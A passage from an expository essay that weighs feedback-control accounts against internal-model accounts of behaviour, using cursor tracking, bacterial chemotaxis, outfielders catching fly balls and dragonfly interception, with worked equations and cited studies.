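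Suppose the mouse's effect on the cursor is a nonlinear function f(o). By the same derivation, good control with the reference at zero requires f(o) ≈ −d, so the hand follows the inverse of f. If the cursor moved by the cube of the hand's displacement, for example, the hand's displacement would follow the cube root of −d. A control loop can produce this curve without computing cube roots, so even a very accurate fit to the curve would not show that the person had learned an inverse model of the mouse.

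In *Quantitative analysis of purposive systems* (1978), Powers argued that psychologists had missed much of what cybernetics offered, partly because they did not describe control from the controlling system's point of view. Marken goes further and thinks that the causal relations seen in psychology experiments are likely to be illusions of this kind. The algebra supports this only where control is strong. When control is weak, the slope clearly depends on the person's own properties. With a = 1, for example, doubling c from 1 to 2 changes the slope from −0.50 to −0.67. Delays and residual errors also depend on the person. To call a published result an illusion, one would first have to show that the participants were controlling something the stimulus disturbed.

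### The test for the controlled variable

Powers's method for showing this is the *test for the controlled variable*. Ordinary experiments look for an effect of one variable on another, but this one looks for an effect that ought to occur and doesn't. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Guess a variable that the person might be controlling.
2. Disturb it, and work out how much it would vary if the person did nothing.
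3. Divide that expected variance by the variance you observe. A result near 1 suggests no control, and a much larger one suggests control.
4. Look for the action that opposes the disturbance, and check that the opposition stops when the person cannot perceive the variable.
5. If the guess fails, or if another variable would give the same result, change the guess or the disturbance and try again.

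Suppose a computer moves both a cursor and a target up and down at random, each with a standard deviation of 100 pixels, and a person uses a mouse to keep them level with each other. We can test whether the person is holding the cursor at a fixed height by comparing the variance expected without the person's control to the variance observed. The expected variance is 100², or 10,000, and the observed variance is about the same because the person makes the cursor follow the target. The ratio is therefore about 1, which indicates that the person isn't holding the cursor at a fixed height.

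The next guess is the vertical distance between cursor and target. Without control, its variance would be 10,000 + 10,000 = 20,000. If the observed standard deviation is 10 pixels, the variance is 100 and the ratio is 200, so this guess passes the test. It would pass even if the person had privately decided to keep the cursor 100 pixels above the target, because that would raise the average error to about 100 pixels without changing the variance or the ratio.

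A variable can have a large ratio even if it is not the one the person is controlling. Suppose the cursor is 100 pixels above the target and 200 pixels to one side. The person may be controlling the vertical distance, or the slope of an imaginary line between the cursor and the target, which is one half. Widening the sideways gap to 400 pixels can show which, because a person controlling vertical distance will leave the cursor 100 pixels above the target, while a person controlling slope will raise it to 200.

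The test can also miss control that is there. The disturbance may be too strong or too quick for the person to oppose, or the reference may be moving. In a simulation by Kennaway, the reference and the disturbance varied equally. The perception followed the reference with a correlation of 0.998, so it varied about as much as it would have without control, and the ratio would have been close to 1. But the perception's correlation with the disturbance was only −0.03, and this near-zero correlation is the better clue to control when the person's reference may be changing. The test can also miss control when two loops conflict. According to *Behavior*, Powers thought that two loops with different references for the same variable can cancel each other's output. The variable then drifts between the two references with any moderate disturbance, although both loops are at maximum output.

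The opposite mistake is to infer control from stiffness alone. A ball in a bowl barely moves when pushed, and gravity opposes the push. The fourth step is needed to rule out such cases, because the ball rolls back whether or not anything senses its position.

*Book Review*, an essay from the blog Slate Star Codex, doubts that the method works for the theory's higher levels. If Lenin was controlling for communism, taking away his pen and paper should have made him promote it in some other way. If it didn't, a supporter of the theory could say he was really controlling his social status. The objection holds against the general claim that everyone is always controlling something, and Marken accepts that no experiment can prove a behaviour has no purpose. An experiment can refute a particular guess about what someone is controlling, as it did with the cursor's height, but only if the experimenter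 can calculate what would happen without control. That calculation is easy for a cursor, but nobody has a comparable one for communism. It might be feasible for a trained network in a simulated maze.

### Targets that people can anticipate

The main objection to the theory's account of tracking is that people follow predictable targets with almost no lag. Signals take time to travel from the eye to the hand, so a loop that acts on old positions should fall behind a moving target. In *Sensorimotor delays in tracking may be compensated by negative feedback control*, Parker, Weightman and colleagues (2020) put the shortest plausible delay at about 100 milliseconds. Their 28 participants, using a joystick, lagged an irregular target by 221 milliseconds on average but a regular, wave-like one by only 54. Many researchers take results like this as evidence that the brain holds a predictive model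 of the target.

Parker and colleagues replied with a small change to the loop. Their altered model compares the cursor with the target's position plus its velocity multiplied by a constant, K. For a sine wave of frequency ω,

sin(ωs) + Kω·cos(ωs) ≈ sin(ω(s + K))

as long as ωK is small, so the loop aims at where the target will be K seconds later. The regular target took about 16 seconds per cycle. With K at 0.15 seconds the approximation changes the size of the wave by less than 0.2%, and an old sighting becomes a good estimate of the present position.

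They fitted both versions of the loop to some of each person's runs and tested them on others, assuming a range of delays. For the regular target, the version with velocity reproduced the timing of people's movements better than the other version at assumed delays above 85 milliseconds, and their overall movements better above 170 milliseconds. The version without velocity worked best with a delay under 2 milliseconds, which no nervous system could achieve. So a feedback loop can follow a regular target with hardly any lag and no stored copy of the target's path. The loop does predict that the target will keep its present speed for a moment, but this is far less than a predictive model of the environment.

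The irregular target is harder for this account to explain. If people simply see moving things slightly ahead of where they are, they should do so for both targets. But although the irregular target's velocity was just as visible as the regular one's, the version with velocity had no advantage until the assumed delay reached about 300 milliseconds. Parker and colleagues say the reason is unclear, and suggest that people may use the regular target's easily foreseen turning points, which would mean knowing something about its path. They also accept that people may learn the pattern itself, particularly when the target moves fast.

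They did not compare their loop with models that make predictions under uncertainty, which can also describe tracking. *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics* reanalysed the tracking of three people who followed a randomly wandering blob. Its model of the person estimates the target's position from noisy observations and an assumption about how the target moves, then balances accuracy against effort. From the tracking alone, the model gave estimates of each person's visual uncertainty close to those from a separate vision test. A plain feedback loop's good fit therefore can't settle whether people predict, since a loop that contains a small model of the target may fit too.

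The clearest sign of a stored pattern comes from an earlier experiment that Parker and colleagues describe, in which people tracked a repeated stretch of irregular movement more accurately than a new stretch, even when they hadn't noticed the repetition. The experimenters did not measure lag, so the improvement may not come from anticipation. But a loop with fixed settings that used only position and velocity would do no better on the repeated stretch than on a new one of equal difficulty. Powers's theory can accommodate the result, because a higher loop could replay a recording of the target's path as a moving reference, but the person would then be storing a copy of part of the outside world.

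## A bacterium swimming towards food

A person tracking a cursor may be storing a copy of the target's path, but measuring the hand can't show where in the brain that copy would be. The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* is easier to examine, because it has no nervous system and biologists know most of the proteins that link its sensors to its motors. It swims towards higher concentrations of attractants such as the amino acid aspartate, a behaviour called *chemotaxis*. Some researchers describe the chemistry behind this as a feedback loop, like cruise control, while others describe it as a calculation of probabilities.

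### Runs and tumbles

The cell swims by rotating thin filaments, each with a motor at its base. While the motors turn counterclockwise, the cell travels in a fairly straight line, called a run, for about a second. When one or more motors switch to clockwise, the cell tumbles and sets off again in a random direction. It cannot steer, but it tumbles less often while the concentration of attractant is rising. Runs towards the food therefore last longer than runs away from it, and over many runs the cell drifts up the gradient.

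Larger cells can compare concentrations at their two ends, but *E. coli* is small and fast, and it compares the current concentration with that of the recent past. If the concentration rises by 0.1% per micrometre, a cell swimming straight up the gradient at 20 micrometres per second experiences an increase of only about 2% a second.

The response has a fast part and a slow part, which Dufour, Fu and colleagues (2014), in *Limits of Feedback Control in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, describe with their time scales:

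1. Attractant binds to clusters of receptors on the cell's surface. Within a tenth of a second, this lowers the activity of CheA, an enzyme attached to the receptors.
2. Active CheA adds phosphate to a small protein, CheY, which then drifts to the motors and makes them more likely to turn clockwise. Less activity therefore means fewer tumbles.
3. Over the next 1 to 30 seconds, two other enzymes bring the activity back. CheR adds methyl groups to the receptors, which raises their activity, and CheB removes them.

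A standard model reduces this to three equations:

a = 1/(1 + exp(f))

f = N(log L − αm)

dm/dt = F(a)

Here a is the fraction of receptors that are active, L is the concentration of attractant and m is the average number of methyl groups per receptor. N measures how strongly neighbouring receptors act together, and α measures how strongly methylation offsets the attractant. The function F decreases as activity rises and is zero at the resting activity. The expression for f omits a constant that does not affect what follows.

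With N = 6, a common estimate, and a resting activity of 0.3, one second of swimming straight up the gradient adds 0.12 to f, which lowers the activity from 0.30 to about 0.28. One second straight down raises it to about 0.33. These small changes have a large effect on the motors because the odds of clockwise rotation vary with at least the tenth power of the concentration of phosphorylated CheY. One second up the gradient therefore more than halves the odds, and one second down more than doubles them.

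### What the feedback holds steady

If someone stirs in attractant evenly, the cell at first tumbles less and then returns to its usual rate. Early models reproduced this only with finely tuned reaction rates. Barkai and Leibler (1997), in *Robustness in simple biochemical networks*, found a mechanism that needs no tuning. Suppose that CheR works at a constant top speed, V₁, and that CheB acts only on active receptors, with top speed V₂ and a constant h for how readily it binds them. Then

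dm/dt = V₁ − V₂·a/(h + a)

Methylation stops changing only when the activity a = hV₁/(V₂ − V₁). This formula does not include the attractant concentration, so the activity returns to the same value whatever the background concentration. When Barkai and Leibler randomly doubled or halved every parameter in a fuller simulation, more than 80% of the altered systems still came within 15% of perfect adaptation, although resting activity and adaptation time varied. Two years later, Alon, Surette and colleagues changed the amounts of the proteins in living cells and found the same pattern.

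This is integral control. The controlled variable is the receptors' activity, the disturbance is the concentration of attractant, and methylation accumulates the error. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000), in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, showed that Barkai and Leibler's model has an integrator built into its structure, and argued that robust perfect adaptation requires some form of integrator. Araujo and Liotta (2023), in *Universal structures for adaptation in biochemical reaction networks*, note that the internal model principle also requires an integrator for any constant disturbance.

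Methylation therefore serves as the stored number z did in the cruise control. Once the activity has recovered, f is back at its resting value, so αm equals log L plus a constant. With α at about 2, doubling the concentration eventually adds about a third of a methyl group per receptor, on average. If the concentration then changes, methylation lags behind and still reflects the concentration some seconds earlier. The receptors' activity depends on the difference between this record and the present concentration. By the standard applied earlier to two thermometers joined by a subtracting part, this is a small structural model, with one part for the present, one for the recent past and a difference that corresponds to whether food is increasing.

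The record is also necessary in at least one species. In *Feedback Control Architecture and the Bacterial Chemotaxis Network*, Hamadeh, Roberts and colleagues (2011) deleted methylation enzymes one at a time from *Rhodobacter sphaeroides*, a bacterium with a more complicated version of the pathway. Cells missing either one of two of these enzymes no longer responded noticeably when attractant was added or removed.

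But the feedback regulates the cell's receptor activity, not its progress towards food. Even cells stuck to a glass slide restore that activity after a change in concentration. The pathway holds no reference value for the concentration of food, and the cell does not keep that concentration constant. It climbs the gradient because its receptor activity departs from the resting value.

When a cell steadily climbs an exponential gradient, log L rises at a constant rate, and methylation can keep pace only if F(a) stays positive, which requires the activity to stay below its resting value. Dufour and colleagues describe the same lasting offset in cells given a steadily increasing concentration of attractant. An engineer could remove the offset by adding a second integrator. But chemotaxis depends on the regulator being slow and imperfect, because if that correction were fast enough, the cell would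 tumble at its resting rate however quickly the food increased, and would stop drifting towards the food.

It also works well only within a limited range of gradient steepness. In simulations, Jiang, Ouyang and Tu (*Quantitative Modeling of Escherichia coli Chemotactic Motion in Environments Varying in Space*, 2010) found that drift speed increases in proportion to the gradient's relative steepness, up to a limit set by how fast the receptors adapt. Dufour and colleagues found that in very steep gradients, a cell's own progress could push the pathway into a state where chemotaxis stops, unless the motors adapt too.

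### The same equations as a filter

The cell also has to cope with a noisy sensor. It needs to respond to whether it is swimming up or down the gradient, but its signal fluctuates for other reasons too. An *optimal filter* is a rule that uses everything received so far to calculate the correct probability of each possibility. Andrews, Yi and Iglesias (2006), in *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli*, approximated the pathway as a device that averages the concentration over time and then takes the rate of change of that average.

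Nakamura and Kobayashi (2020), in *A connection between bacterial chemotactic network and optimal filtering*, went further and derived the filter from scratch. Their cell moves at constant speed along a line and reverses at random, at fixed average rates. It receives a noisy version of the logarithm of the concentration, y. Let Z be the probability that it is swimming *down* the gradient, given all its readings so far. The optimal rule is

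dZ/dt = −R(Z − q) − K·Z(1 − Z)·dy/dt

The first term is a prediction. Without new readings, the probability Z drifts towards q, the overall share of time spent swimming down, at a rate R that depends on how often the cell reverses. The second term is the update from new evidence. A rising concentration lowers Z, most strongly when Z is near one half. The optimal gain K is 2vc/σ, where v is the swimming speed, c the steepness of the gradient and σ the noise intensity.

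To compare this with the biochemistry, replace Z by the log-odds of swimming up, θ = log[(1 − Z)/Z]. The rule then becomes

Z = 1/(1 + exp(θ))

θ = K·y − κμ, plus a constant

dμ/dt = −(R/κ)·(Z − q)/[Z(1 − Z)]

where μ accumulates the predictions and κ is a scaling constant. Apart from the noise, these have the same form as the three equations for the receptors.

| In the receptors | In the filter |
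|---|---|
| Activity, a | Probability of swimming down, Z |
| Energy difference between inactive and active states, f | Log-odds of swimming up, θ |
| Methylation, m | Accumulated prediction, μ |
| Cooperation between receptors, N | Weight given to new evidence, K |
| Resting activity | Prior probability of swimming down, q |
| Methylation feedback, F(a) | Return towards the prior |

Any adapting sensor with an S-shaped response would easily match most of the rows. The last row is harder to match, because the filter gives F a definite shape, fairly flat in the middle and very steep near an activity of 1, whereas the biochemical model requires only that F decrease. With the fitted values, the feedback is about eight times as strong at an activity of 0.9 as at 0.5.

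Other researchers had already measured the real curve in 2010, with a fluorescence method that tracks the pathway's activity in living cells. Nakamura and Kobayashi adjusted two numbers and got a good fit, including the steep fall near 1. This gives the filter theory some support, since Barkai and Leibler's simplest formula flattens at high activity instead. But the theory came after the data, and the steep fall may have a chemical explanation, because active CheA also phosphorylates CheB, which makes CheB remove methyl groups faster.

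The fitted numbers are harder to interpret as knowledge about swimming. The prior was about 0.28, which would mean that the cell "expects" to be swimming up the gradient 72% of the time. The switching rate R was about 0.034 per second, but measurements of tumbling put the correct value between roughly 0.3 and 1. A cell using the fitted rate would rely on evidence about its direction for about half a minute, although that evidence goes out of date in one to three seconds.

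Nakamura and Kobayashi suggest that cells may tumble less in their natural surroundings than in the laboratory, as they do in some polymer solutions. Another possibility is that N is 15 to 20 rather than 6, but that would raise the fitted rate only to about 0.09 to 0.11 per second, which is still too low by a factor of about three. They also consider the possibility that evolution produced the filter's structure without tuning its parameters.

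Nakamura and Kobayashi (2021), in *Optimal sensing and control of run-and-tumble chemotaxis*, tried to explain the prior by adding control of the motors. In their model, the cell chooses its tumble rate to maximise its progress minus a penalty for departing from a constant rate. A tumble reverses the cell's direction half the time, so the natural prior is one half. They proved that the best tumble rate depends on the history of readings only through Z, and calculated that this rate should rise with Z. The filter's return rate therefore also rises with Z, so the predicted feedback curve is lopsided, like the measured one, even with an unbiased prior.

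This explains the curve's shape more naturally, but it explains the resting activity less well. The new formula multiplies the old one by a tumble rate that is always positive, so the feedback is still zero only at an activity of one half, but the measured curve crosses zero near 0.3. The fitted baseline tumble rate is 0.023 per second, so the discrepancy in rates also remains.

### How much the cell finds out

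In *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021) measured how many bits of information the receptors provide about the cell's direction. One bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question with even odds, so a cell would need about one bit per second to determine before each tumble whether it was swimming up or down the gradient.

Researchers tracked free-swimming cells to find out how fast concentrations change along their paths. They also held hundreds of other cells still, exposed them to small step changes in attractant, and recorded both the response of CheA and its fluctuations at constant concentration. Combining these measurements gave an information rate of 0.22·g² bits per second, where g is the relative steepness of the gradient per millimetre. The formula gives 0.002 bits per second when g is 0.1 and 0.009 when g is 0.2, though the result is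 usually summarised as about 0.01 bits per second in a centimetre-long gradient.

A hundredth of a bit typically shifts even odds only to about 56 to 44. Yet the cells use this information well. Mattingly and colleagues proved that drift speed in shallow gradients has an upper bound proportional to the square root of the information rate. At 0.01 bits per second, the bound is about 6% of swimming speed. Real cells reached about 66% of the bound set by their own information rate. When g was 0.2, they drifted at about 0.9 micrometres per second, or a millimetre in roughly 20 minutes.

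These speeds suggest that the fitted prior of 0.28 is too low. In the steepest gradient tested, the drift was about 1.7 micrometres per second. A cell swimming along a line at 20 micrometres per second and drifting at that rate would spend about 46% of its time swimming down the gradient. For the prior to be accurate, the cell would have to drift at 44% of its swimming speed, several times faster than any measured drift.

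The cells get so little information mostly because of slow fluctuations inside them, which last around ten seconds and far exceed the noise from attractant molecules reaching the receptors at random. In 1977 Howard Berg and Edward Purcell argued that bacteria work close to the physical limit set by these random arrivals. But Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2024), in *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, calculated that in shallow gradients at most about 1% of the information in the arrivals reached CheA. The share rose to about 10% in the steepest gradient they considered, mainly because the available information grew more slowly as gradients steepened.

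Endres (2026), in *Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits*, published in May, argues that wasting most of the information need not make a cell bad at climbing. After a tumble, all directions are equally likely, and the gradient affects only how long the next run lasts. In a shallow gradient, the average length of a run at angle φ to the gradient is

τ(φ) = τ₀(1 + Ag·cos φ)

where τ₀ is the usual length and A measures how strongly the cell responds. Averaging over all directions in two dimensions gives a drift of Ag/2 times the swimming speed. Now add a random error η to the perceived steepness, so that g becomes g + η. If the errors average zero and don't depend on direction, they vanish from the average drift. Suppose uphill runs should last 1.1 seconds and noise makes half of them last 1.4 seconds and half 0.8. The average is still 1.1.

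When a cell chooses a direction, errors to the left and right do not cancel. The slime mould *Dictyostelium* appears to sense the gradient across its body and move towards where the concentration seems highest. An error of 60 degrees to either side halves its progress. Endres reports that measurements of its movement fall on a single curve when plotted against the signal-to-noise ratio. The drift speeds that a standard model of *E. coli* predicts for gradients of different steepness do not fall on a single curve when plotted this way.

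The cancellation is only approximate. Endres derives it for shallow gradients and independent noise, and accepts that slow fluctuations tied to the cell's past could break it. The bound from Mattingly and colleagues also limits it. Cells already drift at 66% of that bound, which varies with the square root of the information rate, so extra noise that cut the rate below about 44% of its present value would have to slow them down. Within that limit, the result explains how a cell can do well despite having so little information about its direction, because a misleading signal makes it tumble too early or too late but never makes it choose the wrong way.

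### Telling the two readings apart

The feedback loop and the filter are descriptions of one mechanism, so the equations can't settle whether the bacterium has a model. In fact, the filter description is available more widely than the good fit suggests. Take any decreasing feedback function F that is zero at q. It matches a filter whose switching rate is

R(Z) = −κ·F(Z)·Z(1 − Z)/(Z − q)

This is always positive, because F and Z − q have opposite signs. If the rate can depend on Z, as it does when the cell controls its own tumbling, an observer can interpret *any* receptor of this kind as holding consistent beliefs about some imaginary swimmer. Interpreting the receptor as a filter is informative only if we also require the imaginary swimmer to resemble the real one.

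The filter reading implies two relationships that should be visible across strains. Methylation should be slower in strains that evolved where cells rarely change direction. Receptors should cooperate more strongly in strains from places with steep gradients or little noise, because the best gain is 2vc/σ. The feedback reading implies neither, since integral feedback restores the resting activity at any speed and any gain. The evidence on speed so far is unfavourable to the filter, because the fitted rate is about 10 to 30 times too low for laboratory cells. Adaptation times also range from 1 to 30 seconds among genetically identical cells, which can't all be matched to the same surroundings. Nakamura and Kobayashi reply that this variety could spread a population's risk across different surroundings. In their simulations, a low gain worked moderately well almost everywhere, while a high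 gain did much better when the signal was clear.

If activity is literally the probability of swimming down, cells at an activity of 0.2 should be swimming down 20% of the time. Checking this would be the most direct test, but nobody seems to have done so in freely swimming cells. The information measurements suggest that the prediction would fail in shallow gradients. Activity varies by about 0.09 either side of its average even at constant concentration, and a second's worth of information can barely shift the true probability from 50%, so cells at 0.2 would probably be swimming down nearly half the time. The prediction might hold better in steeper gradients, where the signal is stronger.

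## Fielders catching balls and dragonflies catching prey

Psychologists have two accounts of how a baseball outfielder catches a high ball. Unlike the feedback and inference accounts of the bacterium, which describe the same chemistry, these describe different mechanisms. In one, the fielder sees the start of the flight, uses an internal model of how balls move to predict the landing point, and runs there. In the other, the fielder keeps watching the ball and runs so that some visual quantity stays constant. The fielder reaches the landing point without ever working out where it is.

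### Chapman's rule

The second account began with a result that Chapman published in 1968. Suppose a ball leaves the bat with horizontal speed v and vertical speed w, and ignore air resistance and the height of the fielder's eyes. The ball stays up for T = 2w/g seconds, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. After t seconds its height is

h = wt − gt²/2 = (gt/2)(T − t)

and its horizontal distance from the landing point is v(T − t). Someone standing at the landing point therefore sees the ball at an elevation angle α, where

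tan α = h/[v(T − t)] = gt/(2v)

The tangent grows at a constant rate. If v is 20 m/s, the rate is 0.245 per second, and a ball that stays up for three seconds lands 60 metres from the bat. People standing elsewhere see something different:

| Time since the hit | tan α at 60 m (landing point) | tan α at 70 m | tan α at 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 2 s | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.98 |
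| 2.5 s | 0.61 | 0.31 | ball overhead |

From 70 metres, the growth slows and then reverses because the ball will land in front of the fielder. From 50 metres, the growth speeds up until the ball passes overhead.

The fielder at 70 metres can correct this by running in. If they run at a steady speed u that gets them to the landing point just as the ball arrives, the same algebra gives tan α = gt/[2(v + u)]. Covering 10 metres in three seconds takes 3.3 m/s, and the tangent then grows by 0.21 a second. A fielder who starts at 50 metres and runs back at 3.3 m/s sees it grow by 0.29 a second. The rates differ but both are constant, so the fielder doesn't need to know the right rate in advance. The fielder only needs to run back when the growth is speeding up and forward when it is slowing down. Psychologists call this *optical acceleration cancellation*.

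To see why it works, let c be whatever constant rate the fielder holds, and D the fielder's horizontal distance from the ball. Then h/D = ct, so D = h/(ct). When the ball lands, h is zero, so D is zero too. Chapman's second rule, for balls hit to one side, is to keep the ball's compass direction constant.

### Is there a model of gravity in the rule?

The g in the formula gt/(2v) doesn't show that anyone who uses the rule has an implicit model of gravity. The last step of the proof doesn't depend on g, or even on the ball following a parabola. On the Moon the ball would stay up six times as long, and a fielder who kept the tangent growing steadily would still meet it. Gravity affects how the fielder has to run, but the fielder finds the right way to run by keeping that growth steady.

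The same is true of air resistance. *No free lunch in ball catching* (Höfer, Raisch and colleagues, 2018) proved that if something disturbs the ball's horizontal motion, the path the rule prescribes shifts to match. In one of the paper's examples, a baseball hit at 30 m/s and 45 degrees would fly 92 metres in a vacuum. Air resistance shortens that by at least 20 metres, so a fielder who predicted the landing point without allowing for it would wait much too far back.

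The rule does depend on one fact about how actions affect the world, which is that speeding up backwards slows the growth of the tangent. This geometric fact holds under any gravity and plays the same part as the thermostat engineer's knowledge that heaters warm rooms. The rule's signal also contains too little information to make predictions. Two balls can have the same elevation at one moment and different elevations later, and Höfer and colleagues proved that knowing only the tangent, only its rate of growth or only its acceleration is never enough to predict how that quantity will change.

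A different version of the rule would contain information about gravity. Höfer and colleagues simulated a fielder who always tried to make the tangent of the ball's elevation angle grow by 0.2 per second. For someone already at the landing point, that rate is correct on Earth if the ball's horizontal speed is about 24.5 m/s. The stored number would therefore reflect both gravity and typical ball speeds, much as the cruise control's integrator combined the effects of the hill and the engine's strength. This fielder did worse than the others even when the balls followed perfect parabolas. Optical acceleration cancellation stores no such number, so I think the claim that it contains an implicit model fails, whether or not people use the rule.

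### Tests on fielders

McBeath, Shaffer and Kaiser proposed a rival rule in 1995, the *linear optical trajectory*, in which the fielder runs so that the ball appears to travel along a straight line. They found that fielders run along slightly curved paths, whereas a fielder who had calculated the landing point could run straight to it. Both visual rules can produce curved paths, so the curvature doesn't show which one fielders use.

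In 2009 Fink, Foo and Warren tested both rules against prediction. According to Brown University (2010), eight varsity baseball players and four varsity softball players wore headsets that showed them virtual fly balls, and ran freely in a space 40 feet square. All three theories predict successful catches and similar running paths when a ball flies naturally, so the researchers also made the ball fly in physically impossible ways. The players still moved forward or back in the way that cancels optical acceleration. This is good evidence against a single prediction made at the start, which would have taken them to where a normal ball would land, but weaker evidence against a prediction that the fielder keeps revising.

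Real balls can also fly strangely when they spin and go almost straight up, sometimes tracing loops or cusps near the top. *Paradoxical pop-ups* (2008) simulated these flights, fitted a model of visual control to several of the paths, and compared the model's movements with those of infielders in games. Wang, McBeath and Sugar (2015) cite this work as confirming that fielders cancel optical acceleration even in such extreme cases.

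Critics of the rule doubted that people can see optical acceleration well enough to use it. In 2002 Brouwer, Brenner and Smeets reported that catchers generally set off in the right direction while the acceleration was still too small to notice. *Base on balls for the Chapman strategy* argues that allowing for air resistance considerably weakens this result. Höfer and colleagues add that a fielder could compare the tangent's current rate of growth with its rate a fraction of a second earlier, which requires seeing only speeds.

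The rule doesn't explain how people judge whether a ball is catchable. Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017) concluded in *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach* that people don't base this judgement on optical acceleration.

### Changing gravity

*The predictive outfielder* (Aguado and López-Moliner, 2025) tested the role of gravity directly. In virtual reality, participants watched footballs launched from 40 metres away towards a landing point 3 metres from where they stood. Gravity and ball size were each normal, 10% above normal or 10% below, and flights lasted 3.15 to 3.85 seconds. The ball vanished for the last tenth of the flight, and participants pressed a button when they thought it had come down to eye height. Eleven people each completed about 900 trials.

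The study compared optical acceleration cancellation, combined with a rule for sideways movement, with a model that predicts the landing point and keeps updating it. The predictive model starts from the remaining flight time. When the ball is launched, its distance is s/φ, where s is its diameter and φ its apparent size in radians. Multiplying the distance by q, the rate at which the elevation angle rises, gives the ball's vertical speed. The flight time is then

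T = 2sq/(gφ)

A fielder who used this formula with the wrong g would get the wrong time, and so the wrong landing point.

The two models predict different effects of gravity. If flight time and landing point stay the same, 10% more gravity makes the ball 10% higher at every moment and raises its optical acceleration by 10%. A fielder who cancels that acceleration should react a little more strongly, whether the ball will land in front of them or behind them. But in both cases, people's paths shifted away from the ball, as would happen if they expected it to stay up longer than it did. Giving the visual rule more adjustable parameters did not remove the discrepancy.

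The best fit gave Earth's gravity a weight of only 0.19 and the simulated gravity 0.81. At that weighting, 10% extra gravity makes people overestimate the flight time by just under 2%. It is unclear how people could have known the simulated gravity so well. Aguado and López-Moliner suggest that they picked it up from the ratio of q to φ. But by their formula this ratio equals gT/(2s), and all three quantities varied from trial to trial, so a high ratio could equally mean a longer flight or a smaller ball. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against the visual rule than for this particular alternative.

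The case for a stored expectation of gravity is stronger when people can't see the ball. The button presses, which came after the ball had vanished, suggested a weight of about 0.5 for Earth's gravity. In another experiment, reported in *Catching What We Can't See*, people used a computer mouse to intercept simulated fly balls. They underestimated the flight time in zero gravity and overestimated it in double gravity, as they would if they assumed normal gravity. Aguado and López-Moliner lean towards treating the gravity term as a description of what the visual information can support, without claiming that the brain represents g and performs Bayesian inference with it.

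Their results need not conflict with those of Fink, Foo and Warren, because under normal gravity the predictive model and the visual rule make almost the same predictions.

### Two strategies from one problem

*Catching heuristics are optimal control policies* (Belousov, Neumann and colleagues, 2016) offers a reason why the strategies can look alike. Its simulated fielder tries to end up close to the ball while keeping effort and uncertainty low. The fielder models the flight as a parabola with random disturbances, sees less precisely away from the centre of gaze, and runs more slowly backwards than forwards. At each step, the fielder computes a complete plan, carries out its first action, then looks again and replans.

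In one simulation, the ball flew 15 metres in three seconds, and the fielder started about 6 metres from the landing point. The fielder kept the ball in view throughout. The tangent of the elevation angle grew steadily, the ball's compass direction stayed within about 5 degrees, and its image followed a nearly straight line. The fielder's running therefore matched Chapman's two rules and the rule of McBeath, Shaffer and Kaiser, although the fielder was not using any of them.

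Two ratios determine whether a fielder does better by reacting or by predicting. The first is the randomness of the ball's flight relative to the noise in seeing the ball. If the flight is very random, a long-range prediction is little better than a guess, so it is better to react to what is visible now. The second is the fielder's reaction time relative to the duration of the flight. Prediction is better when the flight is regular and the reaction delay takes up a substantial part of it.

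Prediction can also be necessary when the ball is too fast to reach by running sideways or backwards. In that case, the simulated fielder turned away from the ball and ran, as Willie Mays did in the 1954 World Series before catching the ball over his shoulder. Chapman's rule only works while the fielder is watching the ball, so getting to the right place after turning away depends on something retained from earlier.

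The simulated fielder used a predictive model at every step and its path still fit the visual rule, so a real fielder whose path fits the rule may be using a predictive model too. The simulations don't show that real fielders do this. Aguado and López-Moliner point out that the simulation works with positions in metres and leaves out how anyone would get those from what the eyes receive.

Höfer and colleagues built predictive and visual fielders and compared how they fail. The fielders could accelerate at 3 m/s² and reach 11 m/s, and they started up to 15 metres from the landing point. With no disturbances, good versions of both strategies reached the ball almost exactly. The predictive fielders missed when their model had the wrong drag, but coped well with random noise in vision, movement and the ball's flight. The visual fielders handled drag without modelling it, but missed when the noise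 was heavy. The version that measured acceleration directly did worse even with slight noise, because calculating a rate of change twice magnifies small errors.

Each strategy has requirements that are easy to overlook. A predictive fielder needs the ball's distance and speed in real units and a flight model that accounts correctly for drag, while a visual fielder needs a clear, nearly continuous view of the ball. Höfer and colleagues concluded that a predictive model neither guarantees nor prevents success.

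They also asked whether a learning system would discover the visual rule by itself. An evolutionary search adjusted a policy that turned simulated camera images into acceleration, scoring each candidate by how close it got to the ball. This model-free training produced a policy equivalent to Chapman's. But the search allowed only linear rules that stay the same throughout the flight, which excludes the predictive strategy, and it included no random noise. So the result shows that training by reward can find a rule with no flight model, but not that it is more likely to find such a rule than a predictive one.

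### Dragonflies

A dragonfly waits on a perch until prey passes overhead, then catches it from below within about half a second. *Flight of the dragonflies and damselflies* gives success rates of 83 to 97%. Biologists used to think that a dragonfly simply holds the direction of its prey constant as it closes in, much like a fielder following Chapman's second rule. In a 2015 paper, Mischiati and colleagues concluded instead that internal models guide most of the steering.

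According to the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, whose laboratory did the work, the researchers fixed reflective markers to dragonflies and filmed them chasing either a fruit fly or a bead on pulleys. High-speed cameras recorded the position and orientation of the head and body, so the researchers could work out what the dragonfly saw. The dragonflies made large, structured turns to align their bodies with the prey's path, even when the prey flew steadily. These turns alone would have moved the prey's image across the eye, but the dragonflies turned their heads the other way, which kept the image centred.

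In an earlier report on the experiments, *Active head control and its role in steering during dragonfly interception flights*, Mischiati, Lin and colleagues found that the prey's direction drifted by 13 degrees (root mean square) relative to the dragonfly's body but only 5 degrees relative to its head. The largest disturbance came from the dragonfly's own wingbeats, which rock its body, and the head countered the body's movements with virtually no delay.

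Reacting to the image would be too slow for this, because dragonflies take about 50 milliseconds to respond when prey changes course. If the body swayed five times a second and the head made an equal and opposite turn 50 milliseconds late, the image would swing 1.4 times as far as it would with no correction. The 2015 paper infers that the dragonfly uses a *forward model*, which predicts the effects of its own movements, and a model of how the prey moves.

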